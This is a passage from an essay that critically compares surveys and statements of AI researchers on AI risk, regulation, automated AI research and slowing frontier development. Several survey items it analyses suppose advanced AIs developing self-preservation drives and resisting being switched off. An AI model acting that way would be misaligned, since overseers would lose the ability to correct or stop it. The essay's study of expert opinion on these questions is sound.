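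"High risk" here means a high risk of inequality, concentrated power, lost liberties and lost jobs. Bao's list of harms also included a change in "what it means to be human", but Bao left it out of the sorting because it didn't fit the statistical pattern. Extinction wasn't on the list, so a scientist could be classed as ambivalent and still think existential risk is nonsense.

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) reports the widest gap in optimism between AI experts and the public. In Pew's polls from the second half of 2024, 56% of 1,013 AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of 5,410 US adults. Among the experts, 76% thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public.

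Pew Research Center defined "experts" broadly. According to the report's methodology, Pew listed speakers and authors from 21 conferences, including the research meeting NeurIPS, a conference on fairness and accountability, and trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit New York. It emailed 7,933 people in the United States, and about 13% completed the survey. Few people answered the first invitations, so Pew waited for the academic year to start and added a $25 gift card. Pew did not weight the answers, because nobody knows the true makeup of the profession, and it warns that they represent only the people who responded.

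The chapter *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025) reports that experts and the public share some concerns. Seventy percent of experts and 66% of the public were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were as concerned about bias. They differed more on job losses, which highly concerned 25% of experts and 56% of the public. This is partly because fewer experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs overall (39%, compared with 64% of the public). But experts were more likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62%, compared with 33% of the public).

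### Women and men, universities and companies

Comparing experts with the public can obscure large differences among the experts. In Pew's survey, 63% of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, but only 36% of female experts did. Since the overall figure was 56%, these numbers imply that roughly three-quarters of the experts surveyed were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50%. Female experts were also far more worried than male experts about bias, misuse of data and inaccurate information.

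The UCL survey found a similar difference on bias, which 8% of women and 4% of men named as their greatest worry. Nearly everyone agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, but women agreed more strongly.

Researchers in companies and universities had fairly similar worries. Those in companies were more likely to say the public worries too much about AI, and more likely to name hype as a concern (7% against 4%). They also named jobs slightly more often (9% against 7%), though that difference is borderline statistically significant for groups of this size. Hardly any company researchers mentioned the environment. Pew found a larger gap when it asked about companies themselves, with 60% of experts at universities having little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies.

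### Responsibility and regulation

Two-thirds of researchers would hold the creators of an AI system responsible for its effects on the world, which surprised O'Donovan and colleagues because so many replies blamed AI's users. Bao's scientists had slightly disagreed, on average, with a similar statement, that scientists are responsible for how other people use their discoveries (2.79 on a five-point scale). The wording of the UCL question may have increased agreement, because a university researcher can easily agree that "people who create AI systems" should answer for them while thinking mainly of large companies. Most UCL respondents did think the technology industry has too big a role in setting research priorities.

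The researchers also wanted limits on how companies use other people's work. Only about a quarter would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images. Similar shares of academics (47%) and industry researchers (43%) said companies should need the creator's explicit permission.

O'Donovan and colleagues say that Pew's experts and the public both want more regulation. Pew's question was slightly different, asking whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. In response, 56% of experts and about six in ten of the public said "not far enough", while 21% of experts were unsure. Most people in both groups, 53% of experts and 62% of the public, had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively.

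## Why do researchers disagree about catastrophic risk, and where do they agree?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while LeCun puts it at practically zero. Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why such estimates differ so much. The questionnaire covered what the experts believed about AI, how well they knew the ideas of AI safety research, and whether a short reading changed their minds.

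Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, along with about 100 PhD students and some 20 LinkedIn connections. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and the other groups were very small. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so they apparently come from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship, ERA:AI, which also funded the survey. The industry averages are consistent with fourteen people.

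### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows each group's average score and how many respondents agreed before the reading.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may be moral patients (beings whose welfare matters) | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
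| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
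| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

(The paper's abstract gives 78% for the last statement.)

Field then found that people who thought the risks overstated also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals and that someone can always switch them off. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. The opposite view, of AI as an "uncontrollable agent", is that advanced systems will develop drives of their own and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. The answers in each set are consistent, because a system with a drive to preserve itself would have a reason to resist being switched off, while a tool without goals would not.

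The survey doesn't show that AI experts fall into two camps, though. Field grouped statements rather than people, and counted two statements as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25. At that level, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other (0.25²), so many respondents must have mixed the two views. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them, since 43% agreed with the first and 77% with the second.

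On average, safety researchers were only slightly more likely than academics to expect self-preservation drives in AI systems, but they were far more doubtful that people could switch AI systems off. The two groups may therefore disagree less about whether AI systems will acquire goals than about whether people could still stop them. This is only weak evidence, because the sample included just seven safety researchers.

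Field also asked when people should build AGI, which the survey defined as AI that outdoes the best human scientists. The options were never, "eventually, but not soon", "soon, but not as fast as possible", and as fast as possible. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". Industry respondents were more divided, and apparently 36% of them, or five people, preferred rapid development. Respondents' choices correlated with their beliefs about control. Those who would never build AGI averaged 1.8 on the off-switch statement, compared with 3.4 for those who wanted it soon.

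### Does unfamiliarity explain the lack of concern?

Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" it, which is too low because about 16% more knew a little about it and some of the remaining 63% had heard the name. The share who knew the topic well or fairly well was 47% for the alignment problem and 23% for scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors).

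The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field infers that some skepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting its premises.

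That is possible, but the survey is weak evidence for it. The cause could easily run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read the safety literature and learn its vocabulary than people who find the worry absurd. The sample is also small, with the 15% representing three or four people.

The safety researchers create a further problem, because they know the vocabulary and their work involves worrying about the risk. Suppose a share *p* of a sample differs from everyone else by *dₓ* in familiarity and *dᵧ* in agreement, and the two are unrelated within each group. The correlation across the whole sample is then *p*(1 − *p*)*dₓdᵧ*/(*sₓsᵧ*), where *sₓ* and *sᵧ* are the standard deviations. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of respondents, and they scored 1.7 points lower than everyone else on whether the risks are overstated, an item with a standard deviation of 1.19.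 If they also scored 2.3 points higher on Field's familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, and its standard deviation was 1.3, the correlation would be about −0.21. The 2.3 and 1.3 are plausible guesses, and if they are right, safety researchers account for nearly all of the −0.23.

People can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts, though most of them barely knew the term. Similarly, 43% had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization", the standard name for choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training data, but few people would conclude that they don't understand training.

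Some skeptics made real arguments in their written comments. One respondent criticized a reading for extrapolating from a trend without allowing for a plateau. Another argued that intelligence and autonomy are separate properties, and that current language models have no motives of their own. LeCun has debated the subject in public for years, so unfamiliarity can hardly explain his view. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines also gave the same median risk estimate as everyone else.

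Field ran one test of cause and effect, randomly assigning each respondent one of four readings. Three were warnings about technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Field takes this as a sign that the two worldviews are robust.

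The result may only mean that five minutes of reading does very little. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per reading. With groups that small, the survey could reliably detect a difference between two readings only if their scores were about a full point apart on the five-point scale, or somewhat less if the analysis used each person's earlier answers. So the result neither supports nor refutes the unfamiliarity explanation.

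A better experiment would offer a semester-long course on AI safety to a few hundred machine-learning students, admit half of them by lottery, and measure everyone's views a year later. If unfamiliarity causes the lack of concern, the admitted students should be more worried than the rest. Researchers could also follow the same people for several years to see whether they read the literature before or after they start worrying. Either study should test whether people understand the arguments, since recognizing a term is weak evidence of understanding.

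### What researchers expect from automated AI research

People who know the arguments well can still disagree about how fast AI will improve. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about this disagreement. They asked about AI systems that contribute meaningfully to building frontier models (the most capable models of their time) and about a possible "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one, faster than before, until the process can continue without people.

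Twenty of the 25 interviewees ranked automated AI research among the gravest risks. Field (2026) goes further in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, writing that researchers at the top AI companies worry more about automating their own job than any other. The interviews can't support such a general claim. The team invited 182 people, finding some by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion" and others through personal contacts or workshops on topics such as self-improving models. People who study a danger will tend to rank it highly, although the team also looked for critics.

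The interviews show more clearly where researchers disagree. Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. They disagreed about what would happen next and how quickly. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers see the newest systems first, but people who expect explosive growth are also more likely to take jobs at these companies.

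Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. The rest thought it would depend on the company or on government action. The usual argument for secrecy was that releasing such a model would help competitors. Ten participants also mentioned limited computing power, since chips that serve customers can't be used for research. In favor of release, ten participants pointed out that companies need revenue and investors. The startup founder among them said that holding a model back is expensive when a company has to raise billions of dollars every year.

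These expectations help explain which safeguards participants favored. They worried most often about concentrated power and rapid progress in secret, and almost all of them supported measures to make companies more transparent. Transparency is useful whether progress is fast or slow. Participants were split on "red lines", limits that would trigger a major response from developers or governments if an AI system crossed them. A regulator has to decide in advance where to put a red line, which is hard when experts can't agree on what to expect.

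### Agreeing on precautions without agreeing on the odds

People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe can still agree on precautions with small drawbacks. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and a precaution would cut its probability by a tenth. If the probability is 1%, the precaution prevents an average of 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1 unit of harm. If it is 20%, the precaution prevents 20. Someone who believes the first figure and someone who believes the second will both accept a safety test whose drawbacks amount to half a unit, but they will disagree about a long pause whose drawbacks amount to 10.

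For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Jonas Schuett, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 leading experts from universities, civil society and AGI labs (companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that aim to build AGI) to take a survey. The 51 who responded rated 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, and on average they agreed with every one. 98% agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment, test models for dangerous capabilities, let third parties audit them, restrict unsafe uses, and have people try to make the models misbehave (red teaming).

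Of the 51 experts, 98% is all but one. But Schuett's team chose them for their standing in the debate about advanced AI, so the result is weak evidence of what machine-learning researchers in general think. It also dates from 2023, when labs had much weaker models and less experience of testing them. And it is easy to agree that a lab "should" commission an audit when the statement doesn't include the audit's cost or how long it would delay a release.

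Field's respondents, a broader group, also agreed more about precaution than about how dangerous AI is. Although 43% thought the risks were overstated, only 17% thought safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

### Slowing down in 2026

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a poll in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Support for a slowdown is a stronger sign of concern than support for audits, because a slowdown requires a far greater sacrifice.

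The figure alone can't show that opinion changed, because the result also depends on whom the pollsters asked and how they worded the question. It also combines people who want slightly slower progress with people who want none at all. In the closest earlier result, from the 2024 UCL survey, 40% opposed developing AI as quickly as possible. Some of them may have been happy with the current pace, so fewer than 40% may have wanted a slowdown. A majority two years later would therefore look like a substantial rise if both polls had sampled the same kind of researcher. Even then, the comparison would be imperfect, because the UCL question was about AI in general, and a person can want medical AI as soon as possible but want frontier models delayed.

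The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reports that 272 "AI risk experts" from industry, academia, government and the community considered AI a severe threat to national security, finance and the information technology sector. People who specialize in a risk probably rate it higher than people who publish machine-learning papers typically do, so this result is not a sign that the UCL respondents have changed their minds.

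### What an open letter can and can't show

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that their employers might be close to automating AI research and that AI capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

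The number of signatories grew from 1,171 to 1,386, but the extra 215 names may show only that the organizers reached more people. Unlike a poll, a count of signatories doesn't estimate how opinion is spread across a group. Employees who didn't sign may have opposed the statement, been undecided, feared the reaction at work or never heard of it. The signatories also weren't a cross-section of the companies' employees. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the most prominent employees had signed at a higher rate, and thought the organizers had concentrated on them.

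Fortune (2026) described the letter's language as careful and slightly vague. The letter requests the ability to slow down later, so its signatories should not be counted as votes for a slowdown. Mowshowitz stresses the same distinction, and had considered it premature to force laboratories to slow down. The letter and the November poll therefore measure different things, even though both concern the pace of AI.

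The signatories' comments show that people with very different views could sign the same carefully worded request. Jasjeet Sekhon refers to "the coming intelligence explosion", while Laura Weidinger writes conditionally, "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge about a "possible need" for coordination. Ilya Sutskever warned that a badly implemented system could make matters worse.

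One advantage of letters over anonymous polls is that the names are public. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan both signed, and both help direct the work that the statement is about. The academic surveys reach few people in such positions, and Field's had only about fourteen respondents from industry. To learn how opinion is divided inside the companies, a pollster would have to survey a random sample of their employees anonymously about the letter's request, with "oppose" and "don't know" among the options.
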